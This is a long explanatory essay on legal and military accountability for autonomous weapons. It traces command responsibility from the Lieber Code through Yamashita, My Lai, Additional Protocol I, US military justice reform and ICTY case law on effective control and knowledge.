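# Command responsibility for autonomous weapons: military discipline and accountability

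## What commanders answer for, and why autonomous weapons make it disputed

Command responsibility is a rule of criminal law that makes a military superior liable for subordinates' crimes that the superior failed to prevent or punish. It applies only where the superior had effective control, meaning the actual ability to prevent or punish those crimes. The rule presupposes human subordinates, but autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. This has led to disputes over whether the rule still works and what purpose is served by holding commanders responsible at all.

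Armed forces have traditionally argued that commanders must be held accountable so that their forces obey orders, stay united and fight lawfully, known in military law as good order and discipline. People who reason this way see little new in an autonomous weapon, because the officer who decides to use it answers to superiors for the result, as with an artillery barrage. President Trump took a similar position in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), where he ordered national security agencies to adopt AI faster and attributed public trust in the armed forces to "an unbroken chain of command and accountability".

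Critics also want the rules to serve people outside the force. Gerald Mako argues in *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (Lieber Institute, 2026) that when courts can't hold anyone responsible for an unlawful death, victims get no justice and the law no longer deters careless use. *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (Oxford Political Review, 2026) focuses on the victim's right to a remedy, which is hard to exercise when nobody can identify the perpetrator or reconstruct the decision to kill.

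The critics also want accountability to keep weapons safe while rival states hurry to field them. In September 2026 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) describes the command as a response to a purchasing system that could not keep pace with the technology. Three months earlier a US senator, Gallego (2026), had written to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the danger if faster rules shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. In its *Frequently asked questions* (2026) on military AI, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, describes an arms race as already under way and warns that the new technologies often increase the risk to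 civilians.

Military discipline often serves the critics' aims, since an officer who expects to answer for a botched strike has a reason to check the weapon first. It stops serving them when the force has dealt with its officer and considers the matter closed, but the victim's family has no verdict and the same software remains in service.

### Answering for a crime and answering for a command

Suppose a junior officer on night watch misreads a chart and runs a ship onto a reef while the captain sleeps. Nobody has committed a war crime, so command responsibility does not arise. The navy will still call the captain to account, because the captain trained the watch, wrote the standing orders and decided it was safe to go to bed. This is command accountability, the duty to answer to superiors for everything the command does, whether or not a crime occurred. Superiors enforce it by reprimand,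 removal or military trial.

Global Military Justice Reform (2018), a blog on military law, describes two such cases from the US Coast Guard. The service tried the commander of the cutter *Owasco* by general court-martial, its most serious form of trial, after the ship grounded within sight of the Coast Guard Academy. The prosecutor described him as a passenger on his own ship. The service also prosecuted the commander of the *Mesquite*, a buoy tender lost on the Great Lakes with no deaths. His conviction did not stand, and he received his punishment at an Admiral's Mast, a disciplinary hearing rather than a trial. Accountability can therefore lead to a trial, but the officer is tried for his own handling of the ship, not for someone else's crime.

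A commander's accountability can also outlast an acquittal. An article in War on the Rocks describes a collision at sea after which the captain was acquitted of all charges because the US Navy could not prove a criminal case. Admiral James L. Holloway III, then the head of the Navy, saw accountability slipping and wrote to every commanding officer to restate that a captain's responsibility aboard is absolute. The same magazine quotes a 1952 *Wall Street Journal* editorial on "the cruel business of accountability", written after the destroyer *Hobson* and the carrier *Wasp* collided and 176 men died. According to the magazine, the editorial called it cruel because it fell on good men who had made an error of judgement under great stress.

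People have long disagreed about how far up the chain of command accountability should go. US Navy Regulations call the responsibility of command "absolute", and some naval commentators conclude that only the captain should be blamed for an accident, since spreading the blame dilutes the captain's duty. An article in War on the Rocks disputes this, arguing that the officers of the destroyer *Fitzgerald* made poor choices after people far from the ship had spent decades cutting crews, training and maintenance. Autonomous weapons intensify this disagreement because much of what determines their behaviour happens before any commander receives them. The American chain of command, as NDU Press (2017) describes it, runs from the president down to the lowest private, with each subordinate commander holding authority granted from above. It does not include an engineer at a company that trained the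 target-recognition software.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to use force against it. The department first issued the policy in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The 2012 text said "human operator". The revision drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out, so the meaning has not changed.

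The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) uses nearly the same definition and explains how the weapons work. After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure heat, shape, speed, radar return or some other signal. The weapon strikes when the readings match a "target profile", a generalised description such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle.

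Neither definition requires AI. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) finds that the US, ICRC and Human Rights Watch definitions largely agree and are broad enough to include equipment that has existed for decades. The ICRC's examples include mines, guns that shoot down missiles close to a ship, and systems that protect vehicles from incoming projectiles. The US directive counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator supervises it and can stop it. The ICRC calls mines unsophisticated autonomous weapons, while the directive does not cover them.

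The important words for a commander are "select targets". Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous rather than autonomous if it is meant to attack only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, so an officer who sends a missile against the tank column on the north road has selected the target. If the officer instead sends it to find any tank of a certain model in the valley, the weapon selects the target, because a model of tank is not a specific group.

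A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets, but a person decides whether to attack. *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, by the lawyer Davit Khachatryan, gives the examples of Gospel and Lavender, which Israeli analysts relied on in 2024 to generate target lists. It also mentions the Pentagon's Replicator programme for swarms of autonomous drones. In practice, the difference between a decision-support system and an autonomous weapon can be small. Mako cites reports that Israeli operators approved AI-generated targets after 20 seconds on average.

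The pilot of a remotely piloted drone may sit on another continent but still chooses the target and the moment of attack. The ICRC's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) on drones calls these aircraft central to many military operations. Their use raises hard questions about who may lawfully be targeted, but there is no doubt that a person chose the target. Human control is less clear with loitering munitions, which are armed aircraft that circle over an area until a target appears. Mako notes that models such as the Israeli Harop and the Turkish Kargu-2 blur the boundary between supervised operation and full autonomy.

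The American wording may change, since NSPM-11 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, wants to update the existing categories but otherwise keep them. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes treating the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system in its own right, which could bring some decision-support tools inside the definition.

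### From a wrongful strike to a guilty person

Every attack must comply with three main rules of the law of armed conflict. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. The rule of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take constant care to spare civilians, for instance by verifying the target or calling off the attack when the facts change.

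All three assume that somebody looks at a particular target in particular circumstances. With an autonomous weapon, that person chooses a type of target, an area and a period of time, and sensor readings then determine which object the weapon hits. For example, an officer might launch a loitering munition to attack armoured vehicles inside a ten-kilometre square over the next two hours. Ninety minutes later, it could destroy a bulldozer that villagers are using to clear rubble. The officer would not have known the bulldozer was there.

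The ICRC holds that each attack begins when a person activates the weapon, so the commander must decide at that moment whether every possible strike, anywhere in the area and at any time in the period, would be lawful. It concedes that lawyers disagree about when an attack begins. The judgement is harder for some targets than others. An incoming missile or a warship is a military objective by its nature and will still be one in two hours. A house is an objective only while the enemy makes military use of it, and a soldier who surrenders gains protection at once, but a generalised target profile can easily miss the surrender. Most autonomous weapons now in service attack missiles, radars and ships, usually under supervision and away from civilians, so current use mostly involves the easier cases. The ICRC is concerned about the trend towards swarms, offensive loitering munitions and a wider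 range of targets. It considers a weapon whose effects the user cannot understand or predict unlawful in itself, and likens its use to blind firing.

Even if the strike on the bulldozer broke one of these rules, it was not necessarily a crime, because criminal guilt also requires a mental element, which lawyers grade. The officer acted with intent if he wanted the weapon to hit civilians, and with knowledge if he was aware that it would, whether or not he wanted it to. He was reckless if he recognised a serious and unjustified risk and went ahead, and negligent if he did not recognise the risk but a reasonable officer in his place would have. War crimes generally require more than negligence. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) states that intent, knowledge or recklessness must link a person to an unlawful attack, and that this link is hard to show when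 the weapon's behaviour is unpredictable. If neither the officer nor the programmer had any of these mental states, there is a responsibility gap, meaning a wrongful death for which no person meets the conditions for blame or punishment.

Most of the difficulty lies in deciding whether a commander was reckless. The US directive aims to reduce unintended strikes to "acceptable levels", and states that this does not mean the lowest possible risk. So an officer may know from test reports that a weapon misidentifies one vehicle in two hundred, but not whether it will misidentify a particular bulldozer. Whether he was reckless depends on whether that error rate was tolerable where and when the weapon was used, and on how closely the tests resembled those conditions.

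Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law, objects to the comparison that critics draw. He compares the mistakes of autonomous weapons with those of soldiers, and expects weapons without fear or bias to aim more accurately. In reply, *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) attributes the accountability gap instead to people's reduced control over such weapons. Both points can be true. If Heller is right about accuracy, fewer people will die wrongly, which is a large part of what the critics want. The villagers with the bulldozer would still be no closer to a verdict, though they might not have got one for a soldier's honest mistake either.

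Under command responsibility, as Jenks and Roff (2022) describe the present theory in *AI Enabled Weapons*, commanders are criminally liable for their subordinates' foreseeable violations even without evidence that they shared the subordinate's guilty state of mind. The theory seems a natural way around the problem because prosecutors have less to prove, but it requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and a munition cannot commit one. Jenks and Roff think the theory will have to shift. Mako argues at one point that the theory fails for autonomous weapons and at another that it offers a key mechanism for them. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, propose adapting command responsibility, together with the rules on accessories to a crime.

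State responsibility is a state's duty under international law to answer for its unlawful acts and repair the harm. It does not depend on any one person's mental state, so a state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. Mako doubts that it helps much, partly because an unpredictable strike without specific human direction may be hard to attribute to a state. That doubt seems overstated. The ICRC insists that a human always makes the decision to launch, and when that human is a soldier on duty, the state has acted through its own agent. Mako's practical objections are stronger. State immunity often blocks victims' claims in court, and governments may classify the design and training data that would show what went wrong.

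The officer's superiors face none of these obstacles. They can relieve him of command the next morning because he launched the weapon and they no longer trust his judgement. They do not have to prove what he knew about the bulldozer.

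## Good order and discipline as the reason for holding commanders to answer, 1863–2023

An army can relieve an officer without proving a crime because it treats a unit's conduct as its commander's own work. The law of armed conflict has relied on the same arrangement since the nineteenth century. It permits soldiers to kill in ways that would be murder for anyone else, provided someone with authority over them keeps the killing within the rules. Lawyers call this requirement responsible command, and both command accountability and command responsibility depend on it.

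### Commanders as enforcers

In April 1863, during the American Civil War, President Lincoln issued a code of conduct for the Union army, drafted largely by the law professor Francis Lieber. The Lieber Code treated commanders mainly as enforcers. Article 44 prohibited pillage, rape and the killing of inhabitants on pain of death, and a superior could kill on the spot a soldier who disobeyed an order to stop. An officer who ordered or encouraged his men to kill a disabled enemy also faced death, but the code contained no general offence of failing to stop soldiers from committing crimes.

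Lieber also distinguished soldiers from men who raided without a commission, outside any organised force, and went home in between. Such raiders could expect to be treated as robbers or pirates. Delegates at The Hague turned this distinction into a legal test in 1899 and repeated it in 1907. Under article 1 of the 1907 Hague Regulations, militias and volunteer corps had the rights and duties of armies if they had a commander "responsible for his subordinates", wore an emblem visible at a distance, carried their arms openly and respected the laws of war. A captured fighter who met these conditions was a prisoner of war, and his captors could not try him merely for having fought.

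The 1907 Hague Regulations required militias and volunteer corps to be commanded by "a person responsible for his subordinates", but did not define whom that commander answered to, or for what. The American case against General Tomoyuki Yamashita in 1945 required a court to decide whether the phrase could support a criminal charge.

### Yamashita and Medina

General Tomoyuki Yamashita took command of Japan's army in the Philippines in October 1944, days before American forces landed. As the Americans advanced, Japanese troops killed, tortured and raped thousands of civilians. Yamashita surrendered on 3 September 1945, and a military commission of five American generals tried him that autumn. The charge accused him of having "unlawfully disregarded and failed to discharge his duty as commander" to control his troops, thereby permitting their crimes. It did not allege that he had ordered them.

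The commission heard 286 witnesses and received 423 documents, and the evidence substantially supported most of the 123 particulars in the charge. Yamashita denied having ordered the crimes or known of them, and blamed his ignorance on the desperate military position he had been in since taking command. The commission sentenced him to hang. In a secret ballot run by one of their number, all twelve of the American, British and Australian correspondents who had sat through every session voted that they would not have done the same.

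In February 1946 the US Supreme Court refused, by six votes to two, to set the conviction aside. Chief Justice Harlan Stone wrote that the laws of war exist largely to protect civilians and prisoners, and that this protection would fail if the commander of an invading army could neglect with impunity to take reasonable measures to control it. He found this duty in several treaties, including the Hague Regulations. They required fighters to have a commander responsible for his subordinates in order to count as lawful, and Stone used that requirement as a ground for punishing a general.

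According to the extracts in the ICRC's *United States, In re Yamashita*, Stone added that nobody contended the commission had blamed Yamashita for failing to take measures beyond his control. A footnote recorded that the commission had considered his difficulties, including the speed of the American advance. Justice Frank Murphy thought this was beside the point. The charge did not allege that Yamashita had taken part in the crimes, ordered them or known of them. As Murphy read it, the Americans had done everything they could to destroy Yamashita's control of his army and then condemned him for lacking it. Justice Wiley Rutledge dissented mainly because the commission had admitted hearsay and sworn statements from absent witnesses and had given the defence too little time to prepare. The Americans hanged Yamashita on 23 February 1946.

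Stone considered only whether the charge described a violation of the law of war and whether the commission had the power to try it. The Court did not review the evidence of guilt, and how much a commander must know remained unsettled. Some later accounts overstate the decision. The International Crimes Database's *Yamashita v. Styer* summarises it as a ruling that Yamashita, because of his position, should have known of the crimes.

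A quarter of a century later, an American military judge applied a much narrower standard to an American defendant. On 16 March 1968, soldiers from Captain Ernest Medina's company killed several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. A court-martial convicted one of his platoon leaders, Lieutenant William Calley, of murdering 22 of them. Prosecutors argued that Medina, who was close by and in radio contact with his platoons, must have realised what his men were doing and let it continue. The judge instructed the panel of officers that Medina was responsible only if he had "actual knowledge" of the killings and wrongfully failed to act, and that presence at the scene was not enough. The panel acquitted him in September 1971 after deliberating for about an hour.

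The instruction at Medina's trial, which required proof that he knew of the killing, was narrower than the Army's field manual on the law of war. Since 1956 the manual had held a commander responsible if he knew, or should have known from reports or other means, that his troops were committing war crimes. The charge does not explain the narrower instruction, because the main count against Medina was by then involuntary manslaughter, which requires only culpable negligence under American military law. Critics have seen a double standard ever since. The commission convicted Yamashita, whose command was collapsing, without finding that he knew of his troops' crimes, while an American captain near the killing went free because prosecutors could not prove that he knew.

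### Discipline becomes a treaty duty

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, settled much of what the Hague Regulations had left open. Article 43 defines a state's armed forces as organised forces "under a command responsible to that Party for the conduct of its subordinates". It also requires these forces to have an internal disciplinary system that enforces, among other things, compliance with the law of armed conflict.

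That last requirement means that the system for maintaining good order and discipline must also enforce the law of war. It must punish the shooting of prisoners as well as desertion or sleeping on watch. In 1977 there were few other ways to enforce that law. No permanent international criminal court existed, and civilian courts can rarely sit near a battlefield, whereas an army's own officers could act the same day.

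Under article 87, commanders must prevent breaches by the people under their control, suppress and report those that occur, make sure their troops know the rules, and start disciplinary or criminal action against offenders where appropriate. The ICRC counts anyone from a strategic leader to a non-commissioned soldier in charge of a few others as a commander.

Article 86 covers commanders who fail in these duties. Under the ICRC's *Article 86* (1977), a subordinate's breach does not absolve superiors of "penal or disciplinary responsibility, as the case may be" if they knew of the breach, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude that it was happening or about to happen, and if they failed to take all feasible measures within their power to prevent or repress it.

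Article 86's wording on knowledge falls between the two American cases. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, in a report published online by the broadcaster SABC, described two schools of opinion after Yamashita. One would convict a commander who should have known of the crimes, while the other follows Justice Murphy and requires proof that he did know. The commission considered Murphy's view the one followed today and discussed article 86 in that connection. That reading of the article is too narrow, because a colonel who leaves reports of killings unopened on his desk has the information even though he does not know what the reports say. The article does not clearly cover a colonel who received no warning because he never set up proper reporting. International courts later debated that situation, and the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court adopted a "should have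 known" test for military commanders.

The phrase "penal or disciplinary" also lets an army treat a commander's failure as a crime or as a matter for his superiors. The ICRC's *Command Responsibility*, a lesson for serving officers, warns that failure to act will bring "disciplinary and perhaps even criminal action". The ICRC's *Command responsibility and failure to act*, which advises governments, is firmer and says states have a duty to make such failure punishable under their own legislation. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, so it has no such duty under the treaty.

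### How American military law serves discipline

Congress enacted the Uniform Code of Military Justice in 1950, and it still governs American troops wherever they serve. Several of its provisions let superiors punish a commander after failures in the unit without proof that a subordinate committed a war crime.

The most useful charge is dereliction of duty, under article 92. An officer commits it by failing, on purpose or through neglect, to perform a duty that he knew of or reasonably should have known of. This is much easier to prove than what Medina's prosecutors had to show, and the penalties are lower. Simple neglect carries at most three months' confinement, or eighteen months if it results in death or grievous bodily harm. The offence is also a wrong against the service. A bereaved family may learn that an officer neglected his duty to supervise, but this is not a finding that he was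 criminally responsible for a death.

Article 134, known as the general article, covers conduct that no other article names if it prejudices good order and discipline or brings discredit on the armed forces. A court would probably strike down a civilian statute this vague, but the Supreme Court upheld Article 134 in 1974, in the case of an Army doctor who had urged soldiers to refuse to fight in Vietnam. The Court reasoned that the military is a specialised society whose members learn its standards through service.

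For lesser misconduct, article 15 allows a commander to impose non-judicial punishment, such as a reprimand, restriction or loss of pay, without a trial. The Admiral's Mast that ended the *Mesquite* case was such a hearing. Article 15 can also be used for serious failures. Colonel Thomas Pappas commanded the military intelligence brigade at Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American soldiers abused detainees in 2003. He never faced a court-martial, but in 2005 a general reprimanded him and fined him $8,000 for dereliction, partly because he had let interrogators use dogs without his superiors' approval.

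All of these tools depend on the commander's discretion. When a commander learns of a suspected offence, he may drop the matter, counsel the soldier, punish him under article 15 or forward charges for possible trial. For most of the code's history, senior commanders also decided which cases went to court-martial, chose the officers who judged them and could overturn convictions. The reasoning was that an officer who must lead a unit into combat knows best what it needs.

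The Uniform Code of Military Justice has no separate offence of command responsibility for American troops. Prosecutors must show that a superior took part in the crime, or charge him with dereliction or another offence of his own. Congress wrote a different rule in 2006 for enemy fighters tried before military commissions, and kept it when it revised the law in 2009. Under that rule, a superior is a principal in the crime if he knew, had reason to know or should have known of his subordinates' acts and failed to prevent or punish them. Victor Hansen, a law professor, criticised this sort of asymmetry after Abu Ghraib in his 2007 article *What's Good for the Goose Is Good for the Gander*.

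### Power and answerability in the same hands

The commander's power over subordinates justifies the disciplinary approach better than convenience does. Corn (2015), in *Contemplating the true nature of the notion of "responsibility" in responsible command*, notes that a commander in combat may order a subordinate to kill a person who is doing nothing aggressive at that moment, simply because that person belongs to the enemy's forces. No civilian superior has such power. The commander also trains the unit, gives its orders and sets its habits long before the first shot. Corn, once the US Army's senior law-of-war adviser, concludes that the commander must do all this in a way that advances the law's aims. If someone else were held responsible, the person best able to prevent a crime would have less reason to try.

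For Corn, disciplined soldiers are willing to risk their lives on command and committed to the legal limits on their own power. He points out that if obedience were enough, the Japanese troops who captured Nanking would be a model force. The law of war also helps soldiers by letting them distinguish killing for the state's purposes from killing out of revenge. He quotes James McDonough, an American platoon leader in Vietnam, who had to make his men kill and thought it equally his duty to "keep them civilized".

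*The impact of military disciplinary sanctions on compliance with international humanitarian law* (2008) supports part of this account. Armies depend so heavily on obedience that respect for the law rests chiefly on the superior who gives the orders. GSDRC, a research service for aid agencies, draws on the same work in saying that disciplinary sanctions teach soldiers their responsibilities and deter them from breaking the rules. Such sanctions promote the law of war only if the disciplinary rules reflect it, because an army can enforce discipline in other matters without punishing the killing of prisoners.

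Corn defends discipline but doubts that the threat of prosecution will restrain a soldier who is under extreme pressure and sees breaking the law as a way out. He wants commanders to build the law into every exercise, so that holding fire becomes as automatic as firing. On this view, holding commanders to answer is mostly a way to influence what they do in the months before a battle. The argument applies fairly well to autonomous weapons. Launching a munition takes seconds, but an officer who expects to answer for it can spend weeks beforehand learning how it behaves and where not to use it.

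Some evidence suggests that such preparation works. Bell (2024), in *Can IHL training influence military conduct in war?*, reviewed US Army surveys and found that training in the law and in norms of restraint changed soldiers' attitudes and produced more restraint in operations. That supports Corn's view that commanders can teach lawful conduct. His larger claim, that a force which obeys the law also fights better, is harder to establish. Corn cites My Lai and Abu Ghraib as crimes by small units that did great strategic damage, and argues that states would not have accepted the treaties if compliance did not benefit them. He concedes exceptions. One of the largest is the Red Army, whose soldiers raped women on an enormous scale as they advanced through Germany in 1945 and still won the war. Lawful conduct probably helps most when an army needs the cooperation of local people or the support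 of voters at home. It would be unwise to rest the case for accountability on the assumption that armies that commit crimes always lose.

In *The Culture of Command*, Pyle (2019), a US Navy lawyer, applies the disciplinary argument to machines. She begins with the 2017 collision of the destroyer *Fitzgerald*, which killed seven sailors. The officer in charge of the bridge had broken procedure by not calling the captain, who had gone to bed. The Navy still relieved the captain and charged him, though it later dismissed all the charges. Pyle then imagines that an automated system had been steering the ship and made the same mistake. She asks why a captain who answers for a human officer who may get tired or disobey should answer for less when a machine responds as programmed. She expects captains who bear this responsibility to avoid machines with uncertain results, which is close to what critics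 seeking safer weapons want.

Pyle herself points out a weakness in the comparison. A captain shapes his officers through training, trust and the atmosphere aboard, but may have almost no influence over software. If he can't inspect or correct the system, he can only choose whether to switch it on. It is reasonable to hold him responsible for that choice, provided his superiors left it to him and gave him honest information about the system's failures.

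### When an institution judges itself

Corn's argument depends on superiors wanting to find out what went wrong, but they often have reasons not to. A serious inquiry can embarrass the service, expose their own orders, and end the career of an officer they chose and promoted.

The killings at My Lai stayed out of public view for more than a year, until a former soldier who had heard about them wrote to members of Congress and the Pentagon. An Army inquiry under Lieutenant General William Peers then found that officers at every level of the division had helped to suppress the facts. The Army charged fourteen officers over the suppression. Only one, the brigade commander Colonel Oran Henderson, stood trial, and a panel acquitted him. The Army dropped the charges against the division commander, Major General Samuel Koster, then reduced him by one rank and withdrew a medal. These were real penalties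 for a general, but the Army decided them itself while its own reputation was at stake, and there was no verdict on his responsibility.

An Army general led the Peers inquiry, and its findings were severe. A military institution can investigate itself honestly when enough people are watching, but this is harder when nobody outside hears about the case.

Sexual assault within the ranks provided the best American test of whether discipline requires commanders to control prosecutions. In 2013 Craig Franklin, an Air Force general, threw out a fighter pilot's court-martial conviction for sexual assault. The law then allowed this, but public outcry led Congress to restrict the power within the year. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand wanted to go further and let military prosecutors outside the chain of command decide whether to bring serious charges. The service chiefs opposed her, arguing that a commander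 who could not send an offender to trial would lose authority over the unit and could no longer fairly be held responsible for its climate. Her bill failed in the Senate in 2014.

By 2021 the system of letting commanders decide whether to prosecute serious offences had lost much of its support. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, conceded that years of effort had not reduced sexual assault enough, but he warned senators that removing commanders from prosecution decisions might harm discipline, cohesion and trust. Congress nevertheless transferred those decisions, for a list of serious offences, to military lawyers called special trial counsel under a law signed in December 2021. Their decisions bind commanders, and the lead counsel in each service reports directly to its civilian secretary. The change took effect for offences committed after 27 December 2023.

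It is hard to say whether the new prosecutors have reduced assaults. The Pentagon's estimate of service members who experienced unwanted sexual contact fell from about 35,900 in 2021 to about 29,000 in 2023, but nearly all of that period came before they took over. There is better evidence from abroad about the effect on discipline, which did not collapse in Britain, Canada or Australia after they moved decisions on serious charges to independent military prosecutors. A panel that advised Congress in 2014 found no sign that these reforms had increased reporting of sexual assault, so the allies' experience is better evidence that such a change is safe than that it helps victims.

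Most of Corn's argument still holds after the reform. An American commander still trains the unit, can still relieve a bad officer and must still answer for the unit's conduct. He no longer decides whether certain crimes go to trial, but that power was never what prevented them. The case for letting someone outside the command decide is arguably stronger for a wrongful strike than for a sexual assault. A commander is seldom involved in a sexual assault by one of his soldiers, but he may well have approved the strike, the weapon and the area in which it could attack.

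The list of offences reserved for special trial counsel includes murder and manslaughter, so on its face it can cover an unlawful killing in war, but it does not include dereliction of duty. If investigators conclude that an officer only neglected to check an autonomous weapon before launching it, his superiors will usually decide what to do with him.

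## How international courts defined a commander's guilt, 1993–2018

In 1993 the UN Security Council created the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). Armies had usually judged their own commanders, but the ICTY's judges could try a commander regardless of what his superiors thought of him. Article 7(3) of the tribunal's statute provided for command responsibility.

According to Northeastern University School of Law, the tribunal first applied this rule in a case about Čelebići, a prison camp near the Bosnian town of Konjic. Bosnian government forces held Serbs there in 1992, and guards killed, tortured and raped some of them. In its judgment, the ICTY (1998) required prosecutors to prove three elements of command responsibility: that the accused was a superior with effective control over the perpetrators, that he "knew or had reason to know" of the crimes, and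 that he failed to take "necessary and reasonable measures" against them.

### Effective control

Zdravko Mucić ran the camp, but nobody could produce a document appointing him. His lawyers argued that without formal authority he had no duty to keep order. The judges disagreed, ruling that effective control was enough to create that duty, even without a formal appointment.

The evidence that Mucić had effective control was mostly mundane. He signed release papers for detainees and decided who could visit them. He admitted that he could confine guards to barracks and report serious offences to military headquarters, and he had removed one guard, Esad Landžo, in October 1992. A former detainee recalled that guards stopped mistreating two prisoners when they heard Mucić was coming. Mucić's own lawyers argued that discipline was far better when he was in the camp, which helped the prosecution.

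Mucić's deputy, Hazim Delić, frightened people more. One detainee recalled being told that Delić was "number two", that he was God and that the detainee's life depended on him. The guards feared him too, but the judges found that prosecutors had not proved he was a superior. They reasoned that the guards might have followed him because he was intimidating and led the abuse, and that his daily tasks, such as arranging interrogations and trying to find medicine, showed only that he assisted Mucić. They therefore held him responsible only for his own acts, not for those of the guards. The judges also acquitted Zejnil Delalić, a military coordinator in the area. The news service IWPR reported that the appeal judges upheld that verdict because influence without effective control is not enough to establish command responsibility.

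A later case showed that even fighting alongside a unit may not be enough to make a commander responsible for its crimes. Enver Hadžihasanović commanded the Bosnian army's 3rd Corps in 1993, when the El Mujahedin detachment, a unit of mostly foreign volunteers, fought alongside it. Members of the detachment abducted civilians, abused them at a camp in Orašac and murdered one of them, Dragan Popović. The trial judges held Hadžihasanović responsible, partly because the detachment had joined his operations and nobody else seemed to be in charge of it.

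The appeal judges reversed that conviction, for reasons given in the ICTY's *Appeals Judgement Summary for the Case of Hadžihasanović and Kubura* (2008). The detachment reserved the right to decide whether to fight, and the corps could have freed the hostages only by attacking the detachment as if it were an enemy. The judges added that prosecutors could not prove effective control by ruling out everyone else who might have had it.

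### "Had reason to know" and "should have known"

Mucić's knowledge was easy to prove because he told investigators that he had been aware of crimes in the camp in June and July 1992 and had seen guards abuse detainees. The judges thought the crimes were so frequent and notorious that he could not have missed them in any case. But they refused to adopt a general rule that a commander must have known about widespread crimes. Prosecutors had to prove knowledge in each case, though they could rely on circumstantial evidence such as the number of crimes, how long they continued and where the commander was.

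The prosecution argued that a commander "had reason to know" if he knew nothing because he had seriously neglected his duty to find out. The judges rejected this because they had to apply the law as it stood in 1992, and the states that drafted Additional Protocol I had turned down proposals from the ICRC and the United States to include the words "should have known". A commander therefore had reason to know only if information that would have alerted him was available to him.

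The ICTY (2001) confirmed this reading on appeal. It found no general duty to know that would make a superior guilty of his subordinates' crimes if he breached it. A commander who fails to set up a monitoring system may face military discipline, but he is not necessarily guilty of a crime.

The warning did not have to describe a particular crime, and the commander did not need to have read it. The appeal judges gave the example of a commander who hears that some of his soldiers are violent or unstable, or have been drinking before a mission. Past crimes were a less certain warning. Soldiers under Amir Kubura, one of Hadžihasanović's brigade commanders, plundered villages around Ovnak in June 1993, and he punished nobody. Five months later his troops plundered the town of Vareš, some 40 kilometres away. The appeal judges held that the plunder around Ovnak did not automatically give him reason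 to know about the plunder of Vareš. He had reason to know once he received orders alerting him to it on the day Vareš was plundered.

States wrote a stricter test into the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC). Under article 28, a military commander is liable if he knew of the crimes or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known". A civilian superior is liable only if he knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

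Suppose a colonel puts a newly formed company in charge of a prison 50 kilometres from his headquarters. He asks for no reports and never visits. Nothing in the soldiers' records suggests trouble, and no complaint reaches his staff. Over six weeks the guards beat four prisoners to death. The ICTY would have had to acquit him of responsibility for the killings, because no available information put him on notice, though his own army could punish him for neglecting his duty. At the ICC, prosecutors could argue that he should have known, because any competent colonel would have inspected a prison run by inexperienced men. If they also proved the other requirements of article 28, the court could convict him. If his headquarters had received a local doctor's letter about bruised prisoners and left it unread, both courts would probably find their knowledge requirement met.

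So the two standards differ mainly for commanders who receive no warning at all, and there may not be many of those. The ICTY's appeal judges saw no material difference between the standards if "reason to know" included a duty to inquire once a commander had received general information. Cases without any warning still matter, because a commander can sometimes arrange not to be warned.

### Measures within the commander's power

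The judges in the Čelebići case declined to list the measures every superior must take. They reasoned that international law could not require the impossible, so a superior had to do what was materially possible for him, even if he lacked the formal legal power.

Mucić had done very little to stop or punish the mistreatment of prisoners. No evidence showed that he had ever punished a guard for it. A witness who worked in the camp said that thirteen prisoners died while he was there and that he knew of no investigation into the deaths. Another witness had heard that Mucić ordered an end to the beatings, but guards beat this witness after the order. Mucić was usually away at night and did nothing to enforce the order.

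In the Hadžihasanović case, judges considered whether military discipline could be enough punishment for murder. In August 1993 soldiers murdered a prisoner, Mladen Havranek, and abused six others at a furniture showroom in Bugojno. A military disciplinary body punished the perpetrators with at most 60 days' detention. The trial and appeal judges agreed that a commander could not regard this as acceptable punishment for murder.

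The appeal judges nevertheless reversed Hadžihasanović's conviction over Havranek's death. A police report suggested that his forces might also have reported the crime to the municipal prosecutor, and the judges considered that referral, together with the disciplinary penalties, sufficient. A commander need not punish offenders personally or ensure that a court convicts them, but for a crime as serious as murder he can't rely on the army's disciplinary process alone.

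### A failure of duty or a share in the crime

The three elements determine when a commander is guilty, but not what he is guilty of. He may have committed a separate offence by failing to control his troops, or he may share responsibility for the murders they committed. The ICTY had mostly avoided the question because its earlier cases combined command responsibility with charges that the accused had taken part in crimes. Prosecutors charged Hadžihasanović and Kubura, however, only as superiors.

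The trial judges in that case reviewed earlier decisions and found that most ICTY chambers had treated a superior as responsible for his subordinates' acts (ICTY, 2006). In the Krnojelac case, however, the appeal judges had stressed that prosecutors charge a superior with his own failure to exercise control, not with his subordinates' crimes. The judges who tried another Bosnian commander, Sefer Halilović, had also concluded that command responsibility was responsibility for an omission. The trials after the Second World War supported both views, and the Additional Protocols did not settle the matter.

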